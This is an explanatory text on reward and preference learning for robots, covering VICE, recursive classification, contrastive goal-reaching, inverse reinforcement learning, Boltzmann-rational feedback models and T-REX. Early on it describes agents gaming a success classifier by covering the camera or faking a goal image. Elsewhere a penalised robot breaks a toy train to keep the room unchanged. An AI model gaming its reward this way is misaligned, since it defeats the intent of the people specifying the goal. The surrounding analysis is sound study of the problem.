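Relabelling needs a way to turn any state into a goal that the state satisfies. This is easy when goals are coordinates or images, since the agent can use the position it reached or the picture it took. When goals are sentences, someone or something has to describe what happened. Some methods for language models build hints from hindsight in a related way.

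### Learning what success looks like

A single target state is often too narrow a goal. The owner may be happy with any tidy arrangement of glasses, and she can show this by giving the robot a set of photos of tidy cupboards. A program can then train a classifier to separate these photos from images of other states. The classifier estimates the probability of success, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of this estimate.

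The agent can exploit the classifier's mistakes. If the only negative examples were random images, the classifier was never trained to reject an image of a hand covering the camera, or of a glass held in front of the cupboard so that it appears to be inside. If one of these images gets a high score, reinforcement learning will steer the agent towards producing it.

Variational inverse control with events (VICE; Fu, Singh et al., 2018) keeps retraining the classifier, using states the agent has visited as negative examples. When the agent starts returning to a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a goal, that state becomes more common among the negative examples and its score falls.

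This seems to punish real success too, since the agent's successful states also become negatives. But those states appear among the positives as well. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible classifier gives a state the score

p(examples) / (p(examples) + p(agent))

where each p is the share of that set which the state makes up. If tidy cupboards of a certain kind make up 30% of both sets, they score 0.5. A misleading state that makes up 30% of the agent's images and 1% of the owner's scores 0.03. VICE's own formula is a little different, because it puts the policy's known action probabilities in the place of p(agent), but it works on the same principle.

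Fu and colleagues tested VICE on a simulated four-legged robot that had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With a plain classifier as its reward, the robot finished between 2.7 and 3.9 metres from the goal on average, depending on the version of the objective, so it had made little or no progress. With VICE it finished about 0.6 metres away, closer than a robot that received the true reward for being at the goal, which finished 1.0 to 1.6 metres away. VICE can do better because the classifier's probability can rise gradually as the robot approaches, while the true reward gives it nothing until it arrives. However, they ran each method only five times, and the results with the true reward varied widely.

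VICE needed many examples of successful states. It used 500 for the crawling task and 10,000 for a task in which a simulated arm pushed an object. A person would not take 10,000 photos of an object, such as a cupboard, to specify a goal.

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* removes the separate reward. Its method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier C(s, a) to estimate whether success will come later if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, rather than whether s is already a success. With suitable weights on the training examples, the probability of later success is C/(1 − C), with distant successes counting for less.

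The agent has to learn before it sees the final outcome, so the method works backwards from success. It trains the classifier towards 1 on the person's examples. On an ordinary step, it calculates w, the value of C/(1 − C) at the next state, and trains the classifier towards γw/(1 + γw), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and w is 0.5, the target for the current step is 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45. The estimated probability shrinks by a tenth with each step away from success, and the agent prefers actions with higher estimates.

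Eysenbach and colleagues report that this method has fewer settings to tune than methods that learn a reward first. It also solved simulated tasks that VICE and the other methods tested couldn't, such as picking up a hammer and knocking in a nail.

### Eighty photos and a few questions

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) made VICE practical on a real robot by combining goal images with a few ratings. For each task, a person supplied 80 images of success. While the robot practised, the program occasionally showed her an image to rate as a success or failure.

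The robot asked about the images to which the classifier gave the highest probability of success, rather than the uncertain cases, because the agent will exploit a state that wrongly gets a high score. In the combined method, a "no" changed nothing, because every visited state already counted as a negative example. A "yes" added the image to the examples of success, in effect giving the robot another goal image.

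The robot worked from camera images alone. These are its success rates over ten trials per task, with 80 goal images in every condition:

| Task | Practice time | Questions | Questions and visited negatives | Questions only | Visited negatives only | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
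| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

We can't conclude much from which of the partial methods failed at which task, because in simulation both gave very different results from one training run to the next. The combined method was more consistent there too. Singh and colleagues add that Christiano and colleagues' comparison method took about a thousand human answers even in simulation. The tasks were different, but it is plausible that the agent learned mostly from the goal images and that the ratings only had to correct the classifier.

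### A single goal and no reward

With contrastive methods, an agent learns from its own trajectories which states tend to follow which actions, then chooses actions that tend to lead to the goal. It doesn't need a reward function or a success classifier.

The program takes a state s and action a from memory, along with a state that the agent reached some steps later. It mixes this later state with unrelated ones from other parts of its memory. Two neural networks turn the pair (s, a) and each candidate state into lists of numbers, φ(s, a) and ψ(state), and the score of a candidate is the inner product of its list with φ(s, a). Training raises the score of the state that really came later and lowers the others. The score then approximates

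log [ probability of reaching the state after (s, a) / how common the state is overall ]

A score of 0.7 means the state is about twice as likely after this action as in general, since e^0.7 is about 2. As in hindsight relabelling, every state the agent reaches serves as an example of how to get there.

Researchers usually had such agents practise on goals of varying difficulty. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) had the agent pursue only the final, hard goal in every episode. They had expected this to fail because the agent's scores for that goal are little more than guesses until it first reaches it, and nothing in the algorithm explicitly rewards exploring.

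The four simulated tasks were putting a lid on a box, moving a block to another bin, inserting a peg in a hole and getting through a spiral maze. A random agent never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each of the robot tasks, or in 400,000 at the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. It learned to move its hand first, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up, although nobody had set these as subgoals. It did better than an agent that practised on a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people, and better than a standard algorithm with a reward for getting closer.

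Liu and colleagues say they don't know why this works. They ruled out the explanation that the policy improves by specialising in the one goal. The agent pursues only that goal but trains its policy on many others drawn from memory, and restricting this training to the single goal made the policy worse. The method was also much less effective when they computed the score with one network that took in state, action and goal together, instead of from the two lists of numbers. In a maze with an unreachable goal, the agent appeared to head towards the goal and get stuck, leaving many places unexplored. A person who sets an impossible goal therefore can't count on the agent to explore everything else.

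More recent work has changed the learning algorithm and the representations. According to Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, all earlier contrastive methods were off-policy, and most handled only continuous actions, such as joint movements. Their method feeds contrastive scores into PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from the current policy's experience. It needs no reward function or store of old trajectories. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) learns its representations from short sequences of actions instead of single ones. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) uses representations that lie on a sphere, whereas Liu and colleagues let representations have any length. In all of this work, the person still supplies only a goal and no reward.

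### What a goal leaves unsaid

A photo of a tidy kitchen shows where the glasses go. It also shows a tea towel, the evening light and the position of the robot's arm, but doesn't indicate which of these the owner cares about. Singh and colleagues chose the bookshelf task to illustrate this. The shelf had more than one empty slot, and the book could go in any of them. A single goal image shows the book in only one slot, so a robot that tries to match the image will put the book there even when another slot is closer. When given examples of both slots, their robot usually used the nearer one.

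Leaving out too much is also a problem. In the cloth task, Singh and colleagues tried a reward based only on the gripper's position. The robot moved its gripper in a straight line to exactly the right place, but the cloth didn't end up draped over the box.

A set of success examples can be ambiguous. Suppose 80 of the owner's 100 photos show items on a shelf at eye level and 20 show them on a shelf near the floor. She may think the higher shelf is better, or she may use it more because it is easier for her to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the agent can't tell which is true from the examples unless it knows how often she tried each shelf. The usual assumption is that she visits states as often as the robot does. A robot that mostly encounters low shelves would then conclude that high ones are better, and might struggle to reach them for no reason. Eysenbach and colleagues also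 derive a cautious version of the objective, under which the agent prepares for the worst case over how often she might have visited each state.

A goal can also be unclear about when it applies. "Be at the door" could mean getting there once or staying close to it throughout. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated running robot both ways. Its average distance from the target was almost the same, 1.35 when it had to arrive at least once and 1.33 when every step counted, but its closest approach was 0.97 in the first case and 2.01 in the second. A designer who picks the wrong reading can get a robot that hovers near the target without reaching it.

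The goal also doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. In Liu and colleagues' block task, one training run produced an agent that picked the block up and set it down gently, and another produced one that pushed it against a wall and flicked it into the bin. Both agents met the goal perfectly, but only the first agent's method would be acceptable with wine glasses.

Side effects are the hardest omissions to anticipate, because people rarely think to mention things that are already as they should be. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door. The shortest route runs over a vase, and she forgets to say that the robot shouldn't break it.

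Shah and colleagues propose that the robot infer the missing instruction from the state of the room. Alice has been walking around in it, and the vase is still intact. Suppose she had two equally short routes across the room, one of them over the vase, and crossed three times. If she didn't care about vases, the vase would have survived with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If she did care, it would almost certainly have survived. A robot that started with even odds should now put the probability that she cares at 1/(1 + 1/8), or about 89%. The carpets give no evidence of her preferences because they would look the same whether or not she cared about them.

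Their algorithm does this for whole reward functions. For each candidate, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have acted that end with the room as the robot found it. It chooses the reward function with the largest total and combines it with the reward for reaching the door. The algorithm therefore infers a reward function from behaviour, although the robot sees only the resulting state of the room.

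The main alternative is to penalise the robot for changing things. This works equally well in the vase room, but Shah and colleagues built other small simulated rooms where it doesn't. In one, a toy train runs around a track, and a robot that loses reward whenever anything differs from the starting state breaks the train at once to keep it in place. A better penalty counts only changes that make other states harder to reach, and a robot with this penalty leaves the train alone. But when the train needs a new battery, the penalty discourages the robot from using one up. Shah and colleagues' robot observes that one battery is gone and the train is still running, infers that Alice wants it to run, and replaces the battery. In another room, their robot finds apples in a basket next to some trees and starts picking more without being given a task.

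The inferences are sometimes wrong. From the missing battery, the robot also concludes that Alice dislikes batteries, because that would explain the state of the room about as well. The robot needs an exact model of how the world works to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway, and a designer has to list the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

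The method also fails if the vase stands somewhere Alice would never have walked. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact and breaks it on the way to the door. Both penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on where she walked. A designer could add a penalty for changes when Alice's behaviour gives no evidence of whether she wants them, but the robot would then also avoid some changes she would have liked.

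## How does an instruction become evidence about what the person wants?

The robot that found Alice's vase intact inferred what she cared about from what she had done. An agent can learn from a deliberate instruction in the same way. Suppose a rug lies between the dishwasher and the cupboard for glasses, and the robot's owner demonstrates how to put a glass away by carrying it around the rug. A behavioural clone learns to follow the same curved path. Another program could look for a reward function that explains the path, such as one that penalises every step on the rug.

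The second approach is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works back from behaviour to a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies the case where the teacher behaves optimally. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as a suitable task, since a driver may struggle to write down how much each consideration should count but can easily demonstrate driving well. Its algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the glass, these might be the number of steps on the rug and the time taken, so there would be only two weights to find.

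Learning the reward function helps when the environment changes. If the owner moves the rug a metre to the left, the clone may follow its old path across it, whereas a robot that has learned to penalise steps on the rug can plan a new way round. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloned policy as tied to its training dynamics, the way actions lead from one state to the next. But a cloned policy is ready to use. A reward function contains no actions, so the robot still has to find good ones by planning or practising, and must do so again in a new kitchen.

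To infer a reward function from behaviour, a program needs an assumption about how people's preferences affect what they do. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard assumptions: people act optimally, they are "Boltzmann-rational", or they maximise causal entropy, which is a related model of noisy choice. The Boltzmann assumption can apply to much more than demonstrations.

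### What else could she have done?

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice that the person made from a set of options. To interpret it, a designer first specifies the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done instead. A grounding function ψ then maps each option to a robot trajectory, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or the press of a button. The probability that the person picks option c is

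P(c | R) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

where R(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the trajectory and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β controls how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she picks at random. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula for comparisons in RLHF, so an option that is ahead by 1 wins 73% of the time. With β = 3, it wins 95% of the time.

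The robot then applies Bayes' rule. For each candidate reward function, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability of the choice she made, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every trajectory she could have shown | the trajectory itself |
| Comparison | the two trajectories on offer | the trajectory itself |
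| Correction | every push she could have given the arm | the robot's path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | switch the robot off, or leave it running | the path so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned path |

A person's push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot bends the rest of the path smoothly to fit. It then assumes that she chose the best available push, so if she moved the arm 5 centimetres further from a vase, it concludes that she probably prefers 5 centimetres to 10. Jeon and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, in which the correction shows only that she prefers the corrected path to the robot's original one. This reading seems safer if she was in a hurry.

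The same method works for switching the robot off, which can be treated as choosing a trajectory where it stands still over one where it carries on. Suppose the robot is about to knock over a vase on its way to the cupboard. Carrying on has a reward of −10 if the owner cares about the vase and 1 if she doesn't, and standing still has a reward of 0 either way. With β = 1, she would almost certainly switch it off if she cared, and would do so 27% of the time if she didn't. A switch-off therefore raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.27), or 79%. Leaving the robot running would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have cut the probability from 50% to less than one in 10,000.

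For spoken instructions, the options are the things the person might have said, and each sentence maps to all the trajectories consistent with it. "Don't go on the rug" is consistent with the robot standing still all day. But if the person had wanted the robot to stand still, the trajectories consistent with "stay there" would have had a higher average reward, so the person would have been more likely to say that.

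### Three routes past the rug

Suppose the robot knows three routes to the cupboard. Route 1 goes around the rug, route 2 crosses one corner of it, and route 3 goes straight across. Under hypothesis A, the owner wants the rug kept clean, and the routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under hypothesis B, she wants the job done quickly, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The robot initially considers the hypotheses equally likely, and β is 1.

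She demonstrates route 1. Under A, the probability of this is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. Under B it is 1/11.11, or 0.09. The probability of A is now 0.67/(0.67 + 0.09), which is 0.88. The robot could instead have asked her to compare two routes:

| What the owner does | Probability under A | Probability under B | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates route 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
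| Prefers route 1 to route 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Prefers route 1 to route 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The demonstration is better evidence than one of the comparisons and exactly as good as the other, so an instruction isn't always more informative than a well-chosen comparison. Before the owner has done anything, the robot can expect to learn more by asking her to compare routes 1 and 3 than by asking for a demonstration. Whichever of the two routes she prefers, the robot ends up 88% sure of one hypothesis. If it asks for a demonstration, there is a 24% chance that she will take route 2, which is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the robot would learn nothing from her choice.

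However, the comparison works this well only because the robot already knew which two routes to ask about. She might instead want it to collect a cup from the corner of the rug. Under this third hypothesis, C, the rewards for routes 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 2 and 0. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, a demonstration of route 2 raises the probability of C from 33% to 62%, while a comparison of routes 1 and 3 leaves it at 33% whatever she answers. A demonstration can therefore reveal a preference that the robot wouldn't have thought to ask about. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning.

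The robot can also combine a demonstration with a preference. In the original example, demonstrating route 1 multiplies the odds of A by e², or 7.4, and preferring route 1 to route 2 multiplies them by e, or 2.7. Together they make A about 20 times as likely as B, which is a probability of 95%. This assumes that the two pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed. If she preferred route 1 only to be consistent with her demonstration, the robot has counted the same evidence twice.

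Inferring the reward also lets the robot improve on her behaviour. Under A, with β = 1, the owner goes around the rug only 67% of the time. A robot that copied her perfectly would do the same, while one that had inferred A would always go around.

### What unlimited evidence can't settle

More than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what various kinds of feedback leave undetermined about the reward function, even with unlimited data and a teacher who behaves exactly as the model assumes.

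One kind of ambiguity comes from rewards that cancel out. A reward function that ignores the kitchen doorway could be changed so that the robot gains 9 for stepping into the doorway and loses 10 for stepping out. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss comes one step later and counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel. If the robot also loses 1 for each step it waits there, the rewards still cancel however long it stays. The owner would behave identically under both reward functions, so the robot could not tell them apart from any number of demonstrations. Researchers call this change potential shaping. It is harmless if the robot only needs to find the best policy, which is the same under both.

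The ambiguity in most kinds of feedback doesn't affect which policy is best as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. The ambiguity starts to matter when the environment changes, which is when inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to help.

Suppose that carrying two glasses at once works nine times out of ten in the owner's kitchen, and that otherwise one breaks. If a safe delivery is worth 2 to her and a breakage −8, the average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. The average would also be 1 if both outcomes were worth 1, so she would carry two glasses equally often under either reward function. In a kitchen with a slippery floor, where half of these trips end in a breakage, the average is −3 under the first reward function but still 1 under the second. A robot that had learned the second would keep carrying two glasses at once there, despite the breakages.

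Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a learned reward function may be almost completely unconstrained in a new environment whose dynamics differ in enough states. The proof applies to reward functions that depend on both an action and its outcome, as in this example.

The remedy is to watch the teacher in more than one environment. If her choices in the slippery kitchen show that a trip with two glasses is worth −3 there, the robot has two equations, 0.9x + 0.1y = 1 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −3. Their only solution is x = 2 and y = −8. For reward functions that depend only on state and action, Villin and colleagues cite proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Their own method chooses where to ask for the next demonstration. It first goes through the available environments in turn, then picks whichever would add most to what the demonstrations so far have revealed.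 It learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed. This helps when changing the environment is easier than getting another demonstration, as in a laboratory that can easily alter an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every trial.

An owner who always takes the best route reveals which one she likes most, but not by how much, so the robot can't tell whether clipping the corner would be a small fault or a disaster. If she sometimes makes mistakes, their frequency reveals how strong her preference is. If she prefers route 1 to route 2 in 73% of answers and β is 1, the gap in reward between them must be 1. Skalse and colleagues point out the odd result that noisy comparisons can contain more information about the reward function than error-free ones, though this depends on the noise having the Boltzmann form.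 It also depends on knowing β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so the same 73% would fit a gap of 2 with β = 0.5.

How much better one outcome is than another matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. If the robot has learned only that an intact glass in the cupboard is better than one left on the table, and that both are better than a broken one, it can't determine whether a 10% risk of breakage is worth taking.

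In theory, the robot could learn the reward for every transition that can occur, including the 2 and the −8, from unlimited Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between clips of any length. In practice, an owner with β = 1 would choose the clip with the broken glass only about once in 22,000 answers, so the robot would learn that breakage is much worse long before it could measure how much worse.

### When the robot gets the options wrong

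When a robot asks a person to compare options, it knows what the options were, but when it learns from a demonstration or a correction, it has to assume them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice a cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

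An error like this can make the robot update in the wrong direction. Suppose the owner wants the rug kept clean, but chairs are blocking the way around it. She can only clip the corner or walk straight across, so she clips the corner. A robot that knows these were her options will raise the probability that she wants a clean rug from 50% to 73%. If it hasn't noticed the chairs, and its designer never considered that anyone would walk straight across, it will assume she chose between going around and clipping the corner, and lower the probability to 27%. A robot that assumes all three routes were open will stay at 50%, so it learns nothing from the demonstration but isn't misled.

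Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people in four small grid worlds containing lava. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward a robot got than one that knew the correct options. The median was zero for every type of error, because the robot often chose an equally good path anyway. Results were worst in the situation from the chairs example, where the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person and overlooked other options that the person did have. The average regret there was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot wrongly included the best option but overlooked none of the real ones, the average was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6.

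When the best option was in both sets, errors did no harm on average. The robot did 0.04 worse when it assumed too few alternatives and 0.04 better when it assumed too many. Assuming too few tended to make it overconfident about what the person wanted, and assuming too many tended to make it underconfident. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, so that the robot is less likely to overlook an option the person really had. Their evidence is thin, with 24 tests for each type of error and mostly random choice sets, but the reasoning seems sound. If the person does something outside the assumed set, the robot can at least detect the mistake and fall back on safe behaviour.

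Another test gave the simulated person a realistic bias. She considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "the place to finish". The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. This one extra option caused a regret of 0.67, so a larger choice set isn't always safer.

The strong inference from an owner leaving a robot running has the same weakness. If she was in another room when it knocked over the vase, she had no chance to switch it off, so her inaction is no evidence of whether she cares.

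### Are people Boltzmann-rational?

Even with the right options, the formula may be wrong about how people choose among them. It allows for mistakes, but assumes that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer and that only reward affects which ones people make. But people often err in a consistent direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known experiment about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true.

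More data reduces the effect of random noise but makes a robot more confident in a biased conclusion. Suppose the owner wants the glasses put away quickly, but often walks around the rug out of habit. In 100 demonstrations, she goes around it 60 times and straight across 40 times. Each trip around multiplies the odds of "clean rug" by e² and each crossing divides them by e², so the robot ends up with odds of e⁴⁰ to 1 (more than a hundred million billion to one) in favour of the wrong hypothesis.

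Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert and a novice differ in what they can judge reliably, a doctor may evaluate a system more carefully than someone trying out a phone assistant, and anyone's motivation can change during a session. A single fixed β can't represent these differences and changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a person would need perfect estimates of the rewards to choose with exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, which is a strange assumption about someone whose limitations the model is meant to capture.

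Jeon and colleagues defend the formula on the grounds that it assumes as little as possible. Suppose a person settles for options that are good enough, and on average falls short of the best reward by ε. Many probability distributions fit this description. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions about her choices, and each value of ε corresponds to one value of β. In the three-route example, the best route is worth 2 and β = 1 gives an average reward of 1.58, so ε is 0.42. This argument is a good reason to use the formula when we know only how far she falls short, so it is weak once we also know about her habit.

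Simple models can also be defended on practical grounds. Lindner and El-Assady concede that such models keep learning tractable and that more realistic ones will probably make it harder. Small departures from the model may also cause only limited error. Villin and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the extra error is proportional to how suboptimal the teacher is. This result is more reassuring for a slightly careless teacher than for a strongly biased one.

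Other researchers keep the formula but let β vary. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a particular answer, then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes it. If θ were 0.5 and k were 10, an answer with D = 0.2 would get a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 would get 0.05. They trained language models on comparisons in which three out of four answers followed a known bias. The resulting model gave the unbiased answer 68% of the time on test questions, compared with 42% for the same model before this training and under 2% when β was fixed at 1. Lowering β equally for all answers didn't help, presumably because the biased ones were still in the majority.

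These answers were simulated, and the method works only for biases the judging model can recognise. For the four biases the model identified less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one percentage point. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because a program decides which of a person's stated preferences to take seriously.

Their method lets a robot discount a biased answer but not learn from it. A robot with a model of the bias can do better. If it knew that the owner walks around rugs 60% of the time out of habit, the 40 crossings would be strong evidence that she wants speed, because someone with β = 1 who wanted a clean rug would walk straight across only 9% of the time. According to Horter and colleagues, Chan and colleagues found that a correctly modelled irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. But the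 bias is hard to identify. Demonstrations alone may not show whether the owner goes around the rug because she values it or out of habit, and Lindner and El-Assady report that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

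## What does an optimality level mean, and how does an agent use it?

A robot's owner may know that her instructions aren't perfect. She might demonstrate how to stack glasses but add that she is clumsy, or name a cupboard but say she is only fairly sure it's the right one. An optimality level is a number attached to an instruction to convey this information. It can differ from one instruction to the next, whereas the rationality coefficient β describes how a teacher chooses in general.

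Metz and colleagues write an instruction as a pair:

(T: [(s⁰, a_H¹), …], r_fb), with r_fb in (0, 1]

T is the target, the states and actions that the instruction covers. The subscript H marks actions that the human chose, and r_fb is the feedback value. A designer can assume that every instruction is optimal and set r_fb to 1, or give an instruction "a certain optimality, e.g., confidence" by setting r_fb below 1.

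Like an instruction, a rating has a target and a value, but its target needn't contain actions chosen by a human. An instruction with a value of 0.8 is therefore much like a teacher's own action with a rating attached. The value must be above 0, so the formula can't express "never do this", even though a teacher might demonstrate a mistake on purpose.

Goal examples don't fit the formula directly either. Metz and colleagues count communicating a desired outcome as instructing, but a photo of a tidy cupboard contains no human-chosen actions. Their general definition of a target allows any set of features of states or actions, so a designer could represent the photo as a target consisting only of states. A value of 0.8 would then describe the outcome, but not how good any route to it is.

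### Three readings of 0.8

Suppose a teacher looks at a panel of ten buttons and says "button seven, 0.8".

She may mean that button seven is 80% as good as the best one. If the best button pays 10, seven pays 8, and some other button must pay more. An agent that has 100 presses should look for that button. Even if the other eight buttons pay nothing, finding the best one takes five tries on average, so the agent earns about 960, compared with 800 for pressing seven every time.

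Or she may mean that there is an 80% chance that seven is the best button. Suppose one button gives a reward of 10 and the rest give nothing. The agent should try seven first. If it gets the reward, it has no reason to try the others. If it doesn't, it should never press seven again.

The number could also describe how reliable the teacher is. Suppose she names the right button 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. Her chance of naming the right button is then 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82, and her chance of naming any particular wrong one is 0.02. If she names button seven, how much the agent should believe her depends on what it already knows. If it knows nothing, seven is right with probability 0.82. But if it was already 90% sure of button three and thought the others equally likely, Bayes' rule gives 62% for three and 32% for seven, so it should still press three. A second,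 independent "seven" from her would raise the probability from 82% to over 99% for the agent that started out knowing nothing. If 0.8 meant "80% as good as the best", hearing it again would change nothing.

An action can have very different optimality levels under the first two readings. A wrist turn of 30 degrees is almost certainly not the exact best angle, but it may be 99% as good as the best. A guess at which switch controls the hall light may be 80% likely to be right, but worth nothing if it's wrong.

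### Weighting demonstrations by confidence

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, use a level that is close to the second reading. They assume that a share α of the recorded steps came from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. Writing x for a state together with the action taken in it:

p(x) = α · p_opt(x) + (1 − α) · p_non(x)

p(x) is how common x is in the whole dataset, and p_opt and p_non are how common it is among the optimal steps and the others. The confidence score r(x) is the probability that x came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule then gives

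p_opt(x) = p(x) · r(x)/α

An imitation algorithm can therefore weight each step by r/α and treat the weighted data as if it were all optimal. The average confidence score is an estimate of α.

Say a household records 100 demonstrations. In fifty, someone puts a glass over the sink, and each of these has a score of 0.8. In the other fifty, someone puts it on the table, and each has a score of 0.2. Dividing each score by the average, 0.5, gives weights of 1.6 and 0.4, so the two groups count as 80 and 20 demonstrations. An agent cloned from the unweighted demonstrations would put the glass on the table half the time, while one cloned from the weighted demonstrations would do so a fifth of the time.

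Using the table a fifth of the time is still too often if the owner meant that she was 80% sure the sink is best, because a robot that believed her should always choose the sink. The weighting is right only under Wu and colleagues' definition, where these scores imply that the optimal policy itself uses the table a fifth of the time. That definition also gives odd scores to routine steps. If good and bad demonstrators open the dishwasher equally often, that step scores 0.5, although nothing is wrong with it. Dividing by α brings its weight back to 1, but most people would probably have scored the step 1, which would double its weight to 2.

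Wu and colleagues' two methods need scores for only some steps. One trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then imitates the weighted data. The other mixes the agent's steps with an estimate of the non-optimal demonstration steps, and trains the agent until the mixture resembles the demonstrations. Since the mixture and the demonstrations have the same non-optimal part, the agent's steps have to match the optimal part of the demonstrations.

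In simulated robot tasks, a third of the demonstration steps came from an optimal policy and the rest from two half-trained ones. With scores for 20% of the steps, the mixing method came close to optimal performance on four tasks. The classifier method learned faster but performed slightly worse in the end. Both did much better than the same kind of imitation without scores.

Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary basketball fans could score the play of professionals, but their scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstration data, not from fans. In one task, they added random noise to the scores and found that both methods still performed well. They take this as a sign that the methods would be robust to errors in human scores. This seems too optimistic, because people's errors often aren't random.

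For example, many people avoid the ends of a scale. If the owner reports 0.6 and 0.4 where the true scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted robot puts the glass on the table 40% of the time instead of 20%. If she gives everything 0.9, every weight is 1 and the scores have no effect.

### Learning from a ranking

A ranking avoids the problem of scale, since 0.6 is still higher than 0.4. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use only the order of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), fits a reward function to give the better demonstration in each pair a higher total reward, using the same formula for comparisons as RLHF. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward. T-REX requires only the states the teacher reached,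 not the actions she took.

This can produce a robot that is better than its teacher. Suppose that in three demonstrations the owner puts away four, six and eight glasses in ten minutes. A robot that copies the best demonstration will put away about eight. Standard inverse reinforcement learning won't do much better, because it looks for a reward function that makes her behaviour nearly optimal. T-REX looks for one that ranks eight glasses above six and six above four. A reward for each glass fits this ranking, and a robot trained on that reward will put away twelve glasses if it can.

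The program compares short snippets of the demonstrations, so it can get thousands of pairs from a handful of them. Some of the labels will be wrong, since a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch. In the tests on simulated walking and running robots, the teachers were partly trained policies, and Brown and colleagues trained the reward function on 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets. In these tests and on a set of Atari games, the learner often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. They also report that T-REX tolerates a good deal of noise in the ranking and can learn by watching a novice improve over time, with later attempts ranked as better.

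Extrapolating is riskier when the reward stops following the pattern in the demonstrations. If the owner always worked slowly enough not to break anything, her ranking contains no evidence that glasses break at higher speeds.

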